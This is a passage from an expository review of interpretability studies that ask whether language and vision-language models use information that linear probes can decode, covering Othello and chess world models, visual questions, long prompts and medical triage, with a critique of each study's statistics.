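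Some of this follows from how a transformer works. Whether a move is legal depends on combinations of discs along a line, and after the last layer the model has only one nearly linear step left to turn its activations into a score for each move. If the board first becomes readable there, it is too late for the model to use it to work out which moves are legal, much like the magnitudes that become readable only near the last layer of the number models. Hazineh and colleagues suggest that the eight-layer model finishes computing the board in its middle layers and then uses it to choose moves.

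The edits by Hazineh and colleagues may also have missed some of the ways the model uses the board. Li and colleagues had warned that changing a single layer might not work, because later layers still receive information about the old board from activations that the edit doesn't change. This could explain why the edits by Hazineh and colleagues had less effect late in the game, while Nanda and colleagues, who edited every layer, still succeeded there. The one-layer model is the better example of information that can be decoded but isn't used, because it played legally 95% of the time, apparently without relying on the board that a probe could read from it.

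### Two routes to the same position

A model could represent most boards correctly and still have an unreliable grasp of the game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) devised a test based only on which sequences of moves a model accepts, not on its activations.

In the short game above, Black played D3, White played C3 and Black played C4. If Black plays C4 first and D3 last, the board ends up the same. White then has two legal moves, C5 and E3. A model that tracks the board should accept those two moves, and the same continuations after them, whichever order Black chose. A model that has learned loose associations between moves may accept a continuation after one order and reject it after the other.

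Vafa and colleagues count a move as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%. Their first test uses pairs of sequences that lead to the same board. They sample 30 continuations after one sequence and check whether the model also accepts them after the other. The model fails on a pair if it rejects any of them. A second test uses sequences that lead to different boards and checks whether the model accepts continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other.

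The tests covered two models from the original Othello study, one trained on random games and the other on games from human championships. The table also includes Li and colleagues' results for legal moves and nonlinear probes.

| | Trained on random games | Trained on championship games |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely move is illegal | 0.01% | 5.17% |
| Squares the nonlinear probe reads correctly | 98.3% | 90.6% |
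| Same board, same continuations (1 is perfect) | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Different boards, legal differences recognized (1 is perfect) | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Games completed legally, 1% of moves replaced | 99% | 66% |
| Games completed legally, 10% of moves replaced | 97% | 5% |

The last two rows come from tests in which Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's move with a random legal one and let the model continue. This hardly affected the model trained on random games. The model trained on championship games completed every game legally without replacements, but almost none when one move in ten was replaced.

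The score of 0.00 probably makes the championship model look worse than it is. Strong players avoid bad moves, so a model trained on their games gives many legal moves a low probability. A poor but legal move might get 1.1% after one sequence and 0.9% after the other, which puts it on both sides of the 1% cutoff, and one such case in 30 continuations counts as a failure. The tests with replaced moves avoid this problem because they use only the model's most likely move, and the championship model still did badly on them. It was also trained on roughly 110,000 games, while the model it was compared with was trained on 20 million, so the difference could come from the kind of game or the number of games.

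In the same study, a linear probe and the new test disagreed more sharply for models trained on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. One model, trained on random routes, almost always produced a legal next turn, and a linear probe on its last layer identified the current intersection with 99% accuracy. But when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model accepted the same continuations in only half of cases. The model scored perfectly when Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn, so the inconsistencies appeared only further along the route.

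The probe read the intersection but not the destination, so the probe and the test measured slightly different things. Still, a probe that identifies nearly every intersection correctly can't show whether the model will respond the same way to two routes that reach the same intersection, because a linear probe can map many different activations to one intersection, and the model may respond to differences that the probe doesn't detect.

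### Learning a new task from the board

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a trained model relies on when it learns something new. They used what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they fine-tune the model on a small task and examine how it generalizes, without reading its activations.

For Othello, the researchers randomly labeled every board 0 or 1, fine-tuned a model on 100 labeled sequences of moves, and had it label new sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. A model that organizes games by their boards should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board, but should not consistently do so for sequences that reach different boards.

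A transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored no higher than one with no Othello training, either for treating the same board alike or for telling different boards apart. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the Othello-trained model scored 0.70 on the first measure and 0.62 on the second, while the other model scored 0.71 and 0.84.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the models were grouping boards by their legal moves, since those are all a model needs for its original task. When they split the second score on this basis, the transformer scored 0.46 for different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. The four other types of network they tested showed the same pattern. After the researchers fine-tuned one of these, Mamba, to write out the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the correct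 legal moves.

The split has another possible explanation. Boards with the same legal moves probably also have more discs in common, so a model that represented every square perfectly might still give them similar labels, especially after only 100 examples. The test would count this against the model. The errors in the written boards are better evidence because they fell on discs that did not affect the next move.

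Another experiment in the study suggests that training on Othello does leave a model with useful information about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to predict two things that a list of legal moves wouldn't reveal. The first was which color had more discs. The transformer already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one starting from scratch. The second was whether Black had more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%.

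These results are compatible with the linear probe findings. Nanda and colleagues' probes kept improving until they had about 100,000 training samples. A probe trained on that many samples can decode the board even if the model doesn't rely on the board when learning an unfamiliar task from 100 examples.

### Forcing a chess model into an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested chess models against an opponent that tries to make them break the rules. They call a model sound if it never chooses an illegal continuation after a legal sequence of moves, so one counterexample shows that a model is unsound. An unsound model can still score well on legality in ordinary games. If 99.9% of a model's moves are legal, it would still make an illegal move in about one in twenty games in which it has 50 moves to make.

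Researchers trained 24 chess models on different collections of random games, human games and games by chess programs. The models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98% of the time. The strongest opponent looked one move ahead and played the legal move that maximized the probability of the model's most likely illegal reply.

None of the 24 models was sound, and this opponent beat most of them in nearly every game. The most resistant models, trained on 16 million human games to predict the next move, failed in under 40% of games that began with familiar openings. When each player's first 30 moves were random, one of these models failed in 86% of games. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that such models seem sound because their moves lead to familiar positions.

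Besides making illegal moves, a model could also fail by wrongly declaring the game over. A model trained on 10 million random games did this in 50% of games and made an illegal move in 45%. Many models also failed once a game exceeded 150 moves, the longest in their training data. Balogh and Jelasity take this as a sign that the models don't use an abstract board. A simpler explanation is that models of this type learn a separate vector for each position in a sequence, and the vectors for such late positions had never been trained. But the strongest opponent usually won well before that point, so untrained vectors can't explain most of its wins.

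Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that in most of the models, the board a probe reads plays no causal role in choosing moves. They had three main reasons:

- An opponent that tried to make the probe misread the board was a weak attacker. Against the model trained on 10 million random games, it won 54% of games, while an opponent playing random legal moves won 67%.
- When that attacker did force an illegal move, the probe had usually read the board well enough to show that the move was illegal. In the same model, only 14% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the probe's board.
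- Training a model to make the board easier to decode hardly improved its soundness. One model trained this way had a probe that read ordinary boards almost perfectly, yet the strongest opponent beat it in 98% of games.

The second result is a good example of a property that is decodable without competence, because the probe's board often ruled out the move the model chose. The third result differs from the one for comparing numbers, where adding a probe's loss to training slightly improved the answers.

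The evidence for a missing causal role is weaker. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues had found that edits there have no effect even in an Othello model that uses the board in earlier layers. Balogh and Jelasity also labeled pieces black or white instead of relative to the player. Their chess probes were more accurate than the ones for Othello, but without joint training they were right on only 56 to 93% of the squares that were occupied or that the probe classified as occupied.

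Balogh and Jelasity also found that the direction that would most improve the probe's reading was almost at right angles to the one that would most improve the model's prediction. Most pairs of random directions are also almost at right angles, so this shows only that the two tasks share little at that layer. They didn't edit the activations to see whether the moves changed. Their results are good evidence that the models don't choose moves from the board as a probe reads it in the last layer, but they leave open whether the models use a board in the middle layers. Balogh and Jelasity themselves cite earlier work in which Adam Karvonen argues for a consistent board representation in chess models.

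A model can fail because it loses track of the pieces or because it misapplies the rules to a board it has tracked correctly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested the use of the rules separately by giving a larger model the full position as text, so that it had no moves to track. They trained it on about 525 million positions, each labeled with the move a strong chess program rated best. They left out every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start, such as three queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same color.

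The model's moves were legal in all the ordinary test positions. Its moves were legal 97.2% of the time in positions with extra pieces, which it had never seen in training, and 97.6% of the time in positions with two bishops on the same color of square. In artificial positions with up to 15 white knights, 90.2% of its moves were legal, although they were rarely good. A model that had only memorized moves for familiar positions would probably have done much worse.

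Mészáros and colleagues see this as evidence that the model learned rules it can recombine in new situations. It is also a reason not to treat the adversarial failures as proof that chess models learn no general rules. But the model would not count as sound, because it chose an illegal move in about one in 36 of the positions with extra pieces, even with no opponent searching for positions where it would fail.

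## Evidence in an image or a long context that does not reach the answer

A question such as "What color is the traffic light?" requires no stored facts and almost no calculation, because the answer is in the picture. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, still get many such questions wrong. Researchers have used probes to find out whether the evidence is missing from the models' activations or present but unused.

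### From pixels to an answer

Most vision-language models join a vision encoder to a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector. A projection, often a small network, converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same form as the language model's representations of words. The language model receives the visual tokens before the question. Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the visual tokens can't depend on the question. The question's tokens gather information from the image through attention, and the activations at the last token of the prompt determine how the answer begins.

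A probe can read activations at any point along this path. If it succeeds at the encoder, the image features contain enough information to work out the answer, but the encoder doesn't receive the question and may not have computed the answer itself. If the probe succeeds at the last token of the prompt, the information has reached the position where the model starts generating its answer.

### Simple shapes and dog breeds

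*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tested four leading models of the time on seven tasks that are trivial for people, such as counting how many times two lines cross or telling whether two circles overlap. The models averaged 58% accuracy and did much better when the shapes were further apart.

The researchers then trained linear probes on the image features of two small open models. The probes scored over 99% on the lines and the circles, before and after the projection. The models correctly answered 33 to 38% of the questions about lines (chance is 33%) and 73 to 84% of those about circles (chance is 50%). Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues concluded that the language models had the necessary information but failed to put it into words.

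However, the probes may have learned to solve the tasks themselves. Image features describe shapes in detail, and each probe could learn what counts as an overlap from thousands of labeled pictures. In one of the study's own tests, a probe trained on circles that almost touched or barely overlapped was also perfect on circles that were further apart or overlapped more, but a probe trained on those clear cases did poorly on the close ones. If the encoder already represented whether two circles overlap, a probe trained on the clear cases should have found that representation too.

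A comparison without probes is better evidence that the language model limits performance. The LLaVA-OneVision models with 0.5 and 72 billion parameters use the same vision encoder, but the larger one was much better at naming a circled letter in a word.

In *Response Wide Shut?*, Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025) also trained a probe on the language model's output activations. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

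| Task | Model | Probe on encoder | Probe after projection | Probe on language model's output | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common objects | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 97.3 | 96.6 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 90.4 | 87.2 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Dog breeds | LLaVA-NEXT 34B | 91.0 | 86.9 | 51.3 | 49.4 |
| Counting one to four objects | LLaVA-NEXT 7B | 94.4 | 95.7 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Left, right, above or below | LLaVA-1.5 13B | 50.5 | 49.0 | 72.6 | 74.0 |

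For dog breeds, the probe on the language model's output does almost as badly as the written answers. The supervision gap can't explain its low score, because it was trained on the same labels as the other probes. The breed is much harder to read from the language model's output than from its input. Chandhok and colleagues attribute this to the training that joins the two networks, since only 0.17% of the examples in one widely used training set concern dog breeds.

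In the last row, the model does better than the probe. LLaVA-1.5 13B stated the position of one object relative to another correctly 74% of the time, while the probe on its encoder was correct 50% of the time. The encoder must have passed on more than the probe could recover, because the model has no other source of information about the picture and a language model without the image did no better than guessing. Chandhok and colleagues infer instead that the encoder loses information about position. But the probe received the average of all the patch vectors, which blurs the information about where each object is, while the language model can attend to each patch separately.

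To check that their probes had not simply learned the tasks, Chandhok and colleagues retrained them on randomly shuffled labels, and accuracy fell to about chance. This control can't settle the question, because even a probe capable of learning the task on its own would fail it. Shuffling the labels of individual pictures leaves nothing to learn that would help with a new picture, whereas a probe could pass Hewitt and Liang's control task by memorizing tags. Training the same probe on raw pixels, or on an encoder with random weights, would give a more useful baseline.

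### How many errors are failures of use?

Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, tried to measure how often each explanation applies. They call an error a representation failure if the activations lack the evidence for the right answer, and a utilization failure if the evidence is there but the model doesn't use it successfully. They asked LLaVA-1.6 7B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B about the color, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs, and listed possible answers in each prompt.

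At each layer, their probe applies the language model's output stage to the visual tokens that cover the object, which ranks every word the model can produce. If the object is yellow, a token's score is the share of the other color words that rank below "yellow". Averaging over the object's tokens gives one score per layer, and a logistic regression combines these scores. A second probe checks whether the model has located the object. In the best version, the two probes together reached an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaVA and 0.91 for Qwen.

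This design leaves the probe much less room to solve the task itself, because the logistic regression takes one number per layer as input instead of a vector with thousands of entries. Veikherman and colleagues also trained a shared probe on all but one of an attribute's values, then tested it on the value they had left out. It did better than the rival methods, though it can't have learned from labeled examples what an object with the left-out value, such as a yellow one, looks like.

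The probes detected the evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. Since any probe makes mistakes, these figures could be too high or too low. Let u be the true share of errors that are utilization failures, and m the share of errors in which the probe detects nothing. Then

m = u · P(probe misses | evidence present) + (1 − u) · P(probe misses | evidence absent).

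The first term can't be negative. Dropping it and writing a for P(probe misses | evidence absent) gives

u ≥ 1 − m/a.

Nobody can measure the rate *a* directly, because nobody knows which errors lack the evidence. Veikherman and colleagues substitute the probe's miss rate on pictures where they have added visual noise to the object. For LLaVA, *m* is 0.156, and the reported lower bound of 77.5% implies a miss rate of about 0.693 on the noisy pictures, since 1 − 0.156/0.693 = 0.775. If 22.5% of the errors lacked the evidence and the probe missed 69.3% of them, those errors would account for every miss. The lower bound for Qwen is 61.0%.

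By the same reasoning, dividing the detection rate on the original pictures by the rate when the object stands out more clearly gives an upper bound. In this comparison, blurring the background raised LLaVA's detection rate only from 86.5% to 88.8%, so the upper bound is about 97%, which rules out very little.

The lower bound depends on the assumption that the probe misses at least as often when the evidence is absent as it does on noisy pictures, which may be false. A probe might detect "wood" because the object is a table, even if the activations contain nothing about what this table is made of. Noise weakens that cue along with the real evidence. If the probe missed only 40% of the errors that lack evidence, LLaVA's lower bound would fall to 61%. If it missed only 20%, the bound would fall to 22%.

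The probe also checks each color separately, so it can detect evidence for the right color even when the activations contain stronger evidence for a wrong one. Suppose the right answer is "yellow", but it ranks second among eleven colors, behind "orange". It still ranks above nine of the other ten, so it scores 0.9. If the model then answers "orange", its answer matches the strongest evidence in its activations, but the study may count the error as a utilization failure.

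Veikherman and colleagues also tried to correct the errors by increasing the attention from each question token to the object. This corrected 25.2% of the errors in which the probes had detected the evidence and 12% of the others, but it made just under 5% of the correct answers wrong. The difference between the two correction rates fits their account, though pictures with detectable evidence may be easier. About three-quarters of the supposed utilization failures remained wrong, so misplaced attention can't be the whole explanation.

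### An ostrich with three legs

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) used pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one edited to change a familiar number. One pair shows an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. Qwen2.5-VL 3B gave the right number for 138 of 197 ordinary pictures but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of the 138 ordinary pictures it got right, it gave the same answer for the edited version.

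Zhou and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to read the count from the last token of the prompt. These probes were small neural networks, which are more flexible than linear probes. But they were trained on a separate set of counting questions, so they could not have learned anything about these edits. When the model's answer followed the familiar number, a reliable probe at some intermediate layer gave the true number a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model.

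Some of these successes could be due to chance, since the true number had to win at only one of many layers. In one example shown, the probe ended on a number that was neither the true count nor the familiar one. It would help to know how often the same probes give "three" for the ordinary picture of a two-legged ostrich.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether these activations affect the answer. They ran the 3B model on both pictures, copied the activations at the last token from the edited picture's run into the ordinary picture's run, and measured how far this shifted the log odds from "2" toward "3". They repeated this at each of the 36 layers, numbered 0 to 35.

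| Activations copied after layer | Average shift toward the edited number | Share of the full shift |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.067 | 22% |
| 27 | 0.223 | 74% |
| 35 (last) | 0.301 | 100% |

Copying the activations after the last layer reproduces the model's output for the edited picture, so 0.301 is the full effect of the edit. The edit multiplies the odds of "3" over "2" by only about 1.35, which is why the answer rarely changes. Copying activations in the early layers had almost no effect. Over half of the full effect appeared in layer 27, and nearly all of that layer's share appeared during the attention step.

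This is good evidence that the count readable at the last token in earlier layers has little influence on the answer. Visual evidence in early layers may still matter, because the swap leaves the visual tokens unchanged, and later layers can still attend to the two-legged ostrich and overwrite what the researchers copied in. Swapping the visual tokens before the first layer would amount to showing the model the other picture. The timing resembles that of addition in Mistral 7B, where patching the numbers mattered in early layers and patching the last token mattered in late ones.

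Zhou and colleagues ran the swaps only in the 3B model. In two larger models, they found that changes in the probe's reading predicted changes in the output much better in late layers than in early ones. The same pattern would appear in almost any model, because the last layers are close to the output.

Training the 3B model's language layers on pairs from the same dataset raised its accuracy on the analyzed pictures from 11.6% to 65.2%. The image features therefore contained enough information for many more correct answers, unless the model memorized the pictures.

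### Answers that survive blurring

If a model uses the evidence in a picture, removing that evidence should often change its answer. Zhou and colleagues blurred the images in twelve benchmarks step by step. On RePOPE, where the questions are about whether an object is present, about half of one model's answers stayed the same at every step. Of those answers, 93.3% were correct, although overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8%.

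Zhou and colleagues conclude that the benchmark rewards answers that don't depend on visual detail. But a model that used the detail in the sharp images, and answered "no" whenever it could no longer detect the object, would produce much the same pattern. Its original "no" answers would stay the same after blurring and remain just as accurate.

In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of each picture that the question was about and selected 83 cases in which this hardly changed the output of Qwen3-VL 8B. Linear probes on the vision encoders of six models distinguished the blurred pictures from the clear ones 72 to 79% of the time, but each model's most likely answer changed in only 2 to 11% of the cases.

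Zhang subtracts the second figure from the first and reports a gap of 0.66 to 0.71 for every model. A probe that guesses could already produce a gap of 0.5, because it is right half the time and an answer that never changes scores zero. Detecting blur is also different from detecting the evidence that answers the question. An answer may rightly stay the same if the rest of the picture is enough to answer the question.

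### The wrong word after a long prompt

Information can also fail to reach the answer when the prompt contains only text. In one task from *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after some filler text, KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, the model has to give the value of KEY1. In the main experiments, the filler also repeats the competing word, "banana", twelve times.

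To answer correctly, the model has to carry "apple" from the start of the prompt to the last token, recognize that the next word should be one of about fifty candidates, and rank "apple" above the others. It can fail by writing something that isn't a candidate, such as punctuation, or by naming the wrong candidate. With 256 tokens in each stretch of filler, Qwen2.5 3B answered correctly in 20% of trials, and in 64% of its errors it named a wrong candidate.

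On those wrong-candidate trials, a linear probe at the last token recovered the right word 73.9% of the time from the final layer, compared with 2% expected from guessing. Similar probes scored 1.9% on the token's initial vector and 8.3% at layer 18. The probe's only input is the last token's vector, so the model itself must have moved the information there from KEY1's place in the prompt. This is stronger evidence than a probe on a vision encoder can provide, because an encoder's output still contains a detailed description of the whole picture.

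The probe may still have had an easier task than the model. Every question is about KEY1, so the probe only needs to find the word paired with that key, which it could do even if the model has not identified that word as the answer. Mixing in questions about KEY2 would test this, because the probe would then also have to use the question to determine which key matters.

The probe reads the model's final activations, so no later layer could use or ignore what it finds. The model's output stage is also a nearly linear readout of those activations, but it ranks the wrong word first, while a readout fitted to about 400 labeled trials of this task usually ranks the right one first. The failure therefore lies partly in how the model's fixed output stage weighs two words that are both present.

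When each stretch of filler was 512 tokens long, the model never answered correctly, and the probe's accuracy on the wrong-candidate trials fell to 39.0%. Some of the evidence therefore seems to be lost as the distance grows, although a linear probe's failure can't prove that the evidence is absent.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* also patched activations from runs with harmless filler into runs where the repeated word had misled the model. Patching the output of certain late attention layers moved the model back toward the right word. Patching some of the late MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately, moved it further away. The paper concludes that late MLPs corrupt the answer. But the patched output came from the run with harmless filler, so the MLPs in the misled run had favored the right word more than their replacements did, and they are unlikely to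 have caused the error. The pattern varied between models, and in Llama 3.2 3B the last MLP helped slightly.

Restating the right value every 128 tokens in the last stretch of filler almost eliminated the errors. With 1,024 tokens per stretch, Qwen2.5 3B went from 0 to 399 right answers out of 400. This shows that the model understands the question and can answer it when the fact is nearby. But because each reminder supplies a new copy of the fact, the result doesn't show that the original had reached the last token. The researchers designed controls with irrelevant or false reminders but did not report the results.

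Reminders did not help Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a harder task, in which one key receives three values in turn and the model must give the first. With 2,048 tokens per stretch, reminders raised its accuracy only from 0 to 0.3%, because the model had mostly stopped answering with candidate words.

Small models differ widely on these tasks. Gemma 2 2B answered 99.5% of the questions about KEY1 correctly at the distance where Qwen2.5 3B usually failed, so a long prompt with a repeated distractor does not by itself cause the error.

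## Medical emergencies a model encodes but fails to flag

A language model can give a reassuring reply to a patient's message that contains clear evidence of an emergency. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models triage messages, separating urgent from routine ones, and whether changing the activations could correct the cases they missed. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct flagged only 65 of 144 hazards (45%), but a linear probe on its activations separated the hazards from 256 benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

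A physician wrote 200 of the 400 cases. The other 200 were messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health insurance program for people with low incomes. Three physicians labeled each case. The hazards included overdoses, severe allergic reactions, 21 privacy problems and 16 cases about taking medication as prescribed. The prompt asked whether a message contained "any clinical hazard requiring action" and didn't list these categories. The model replied in free text, and a parser counted the reply as a flag if it contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

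### Checking the 53-point gap

Basu and colleagues report a gap of 53 percentage points between what the model encodes and what it flags, but they calculate it from two different measures. They subtract the model's sensitivity (the share of hazards it flagged, 45.1%) from the probe's AUROC (98.2%). A model that flagged every message would have a sensitivity of 100% and appear to outperform the probe, although its flags wouldn't distinguish hazards from routine messages.

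For a yes-or-no answer, the AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, the share of benign cases left unflagged. Qwen's sensitivity was 45.1% and its specificity was 84.4%, so its answers have an AUROC of about 0.65. This may understate how well the model separates hazards from benign cases, since a yes-or-no answer doesn't show any finer ranking. If the model's underlying scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, the same answers would imply an AUROC of about 0.73. The gap between the probe and the answers is therefore 25 to 33 points. The gap in accuracy is similar, since the probe was right on 96% of cases and the answers on 70%.

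The parser also missed many good answers. The prompt presented the message as shared by a care coordinator, so the model often wrote something like "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which was not on the parser's list of phrases. With a refined parser, Qwen's sensitivity rose from 45% to 73%, so at least 40 of its 79 supposed misses did recommend action.

### Too cautious about raising an alarm?

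A model can rank cases well and still miss emergencies because it flags only the most certain ones. Suppose a missed emergency costs R times as much as an unnecessary referral. A model that estimates the probability of an emergency as p should refer the patient when

p > 1/(1 + R).

If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as costly, it falls to about 0.09.

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) studied whether the threshold for recommending emergency care could explain why ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, caught only 48% of emergencies in an earlier test. They asked several models for a probability and, separately, for a recommendation. The probabilities ranked the cases with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. One of the models, GPT-5-mini, reportedly ran the service. Telling it that a missed emergency was five or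 ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, without increasing unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold alone should have increased those too, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold doesn't fully explain the service's errors.

Caution can't be the whole explanation for Qwen either. If its answers used a ranking as good as the probe's, with the same bell curves, a threshold that caught 45% of hazards would flag only about one in a thousand benign cases, but Qwen flagged 40 of 256 benign cases. Asking Qwen for a probability would put its answers on the same scale as the probe's, but Basu and colleagues didn't do this.

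### Where the cases came from

Most of the hazardous cases came from the physician, and most of the benign ones came from real patients. The table shows how Qwen's answers did on cases from each source.

| Source | Hazards | Benign cases | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUROC of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 | 47.0% | 67.6% | 0.57 |
| Patient messages | 12 | 188 | 25.0% | 90.4% | 0.58 |
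| All | 144 | 256 | 45.1% | 84.4% | 0.65 |

A classifier that used only the source, labeling every physician-written case a hazard and every other case benign, would catch 132 of 144 hazards and correctly label 188 of 256 benign cases. Its AUROC would be (0.917 + 0.734)/2, or about 0.83, and it would be right on 80% of cases, ten percentage points more than the model's answers. The probe could easily learn this shortcut, since a constructed vignette probably reads differently from a patient's message. Basu and colleagues report results by source for the model's answers but not for the probe.

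The overall score does limit how much the source can explain. There are 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe ranks about 680 of those pairs wrongly. Even if all 680 were among the 8,976 pairs of physician-written cases, the AUROC on those cases would be about 0.92. The answers managed only 0.57 there, so the gap survives. For patient messages, the same calculation guarantees only 0.70. (It treats the reported AUROC as a single score over all 400 cases.)

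The probe may still be detecting little more than vocabulary. It used activations averaged over all the input tokens, and at the first of the 28 layers that average is close to a list of the words in the message. The probe at that layer already reached an AUROC of 0.964 and was right on 382 cases, compared with 385 for the probe at layer 23, which had the best AUROC. Basu and colleagues also picked layer 23 using the same cases on which they report its score.

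Averaging over the message can also hide whether the information reaches the token where the model answers. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, probed three open models on 60 triage cases. Probes on the tokens describing the patient identified emergencies with AUROCs of 0.95 to 1.00, but probes did worse at the token where the model had to choose a lettered answer. Answering in free text instead of choosing a letter raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 points but lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10.

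To find out what information the Qwen probe uses, researchers should train and test it on one source at a time and compare it with a text classifier. Pairs of messages that differ only in one decisive detail, such as a dose, would be a harder test because they share nearly all their words. Fine-tuning Qwen on the same labels would measure the supervision gap.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

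Basu and colleagues tried four kinds of intervention. The table shows how many missed hazards each one corrected and how many correct flags it undid. The controls changed randomly chosen concepts, features or directions.

| Intervention | Misses corrected | Hits broken | Random control: corrected, broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26, 29 |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0, 0 |
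| "Activation patching", strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | not reported |
| "Activation patching", strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | not reported |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7, 7 |
| Truthfulness vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

Concept steering used another model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can turn up or down. The figures are for physician-written cases. The best setting turned the relevant hazard concepts off. Before steering, Steerling did little better than guessing, flagging 35% of hazards and 30% of benign cases. If its answers were random draws, running it again would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and turn about 30 of the 47 hits into misses, which is close to what the random control did. No one probed Steerling, so this experiment can't show that it failed to use information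 it encoded.

The second method used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features, most of which should be inactive at any one time. Basu and colleagues trained one with 16,384 features on 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per feature, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token. They set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the average level those features had in correctly flagged cases, and no output changed. They suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But a small push in a random direction at a later layer changed 14 answers, so the lack of any change may mean that the edit barely altered the activations or never took effect.

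The last two methods are nearly the same. Both add a fixed direction to the last token's activations, so what is called patching is a form of steering. The direction is the average activation for hits minus the average for misses, taken at layer 22 for patching and layer 23 for the truthfulness vector.

At strength 10, the truthfulness vector corrected 19 misses and broke 4 hits, the best result of the study. But Basu and colleagues don't report its effect on the benign cases, and steering that made the model flag everything would also correct every miss and break no hits. They also computed the vector from the same 144 hazards on which they tested it. The original parser decided which replies were misses, so the vector may partly separate phrasings such as "call your doctor" and "contact the patient's provider", and some of the corrections could be changes of wording.

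### Unused knowledge or a poor intervention?

Basu and colleagues conclude that their results suggest fundamental limits to correcting a model by steering it. But the truthfulness vector's net gain was still growing at the highest strength they tried, from 0 cases at strength 1 to 10 at strength 5 and 15 at strength 10. They steered only toward flagging, which is the right answer for every hazard. The 60 remaining misses are therefore better evidence of weak steering than of poor decoded knowledge.

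The best direction for reading a property can also be a poor one for changing it. Suppose one number in the activations is a signal plus noise, and a second number is the noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first, which leaves the signal. But steering along the probe's direction also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the signal. Steering along the difference between the class averages changes only the first number.

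*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) found this pattern in three models. It compared directions at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the difference between the averages did. Basu and colleagues steered along the difference between the averages for hits and misses. They never steered along the difference between hazards and benign cases, which is the distinction their probe detects.

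Steering worked much better in *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026). The prompt paired six nouns with six action words, followed by distracting text and a question about one noun. When the probe and the model disagreed, the researchers pushed the activations away from the average for the model's answer and toward the average for the probe's. The push was half as long as the activation vector. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by an average of 17 points, and from 32% to 75% in Pythia-1.4B. A random push of the same size corrected only 2 to 18% of errors.

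The study also steered activations toward the correct answer without relying on the probe, to test the limits of steering at that layer. This corrected nearly all the errors in several models but only 18% in DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, where no probe could have made the intervention work well. The control shows when a failure comes from the intervention instead of the decoded information. A success shows that the output responds to steering, but the model may never have used its own copy of the information, because a separate classifier could have chosen the target just as well.

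### Detecting an error and correcting it

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to predict whether Qwen2.5 3B's solutions to math problems were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.95. Steering away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 3 points in that model. Using the probe to choose among 12 attempts gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for taking the most common answer. At least one attempt was correct for 88% of problems.

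Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is diagnostic but not causal. A simpler explanation is that the probe mostly detects which problems are hard for the model. When they compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem, the difference in the probe's scores corresponded to an AUROC of only about 0.65, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Such a probe is little help in choosing among attempts at one problem, and steering along its direction can't give the model a solution it lacks.

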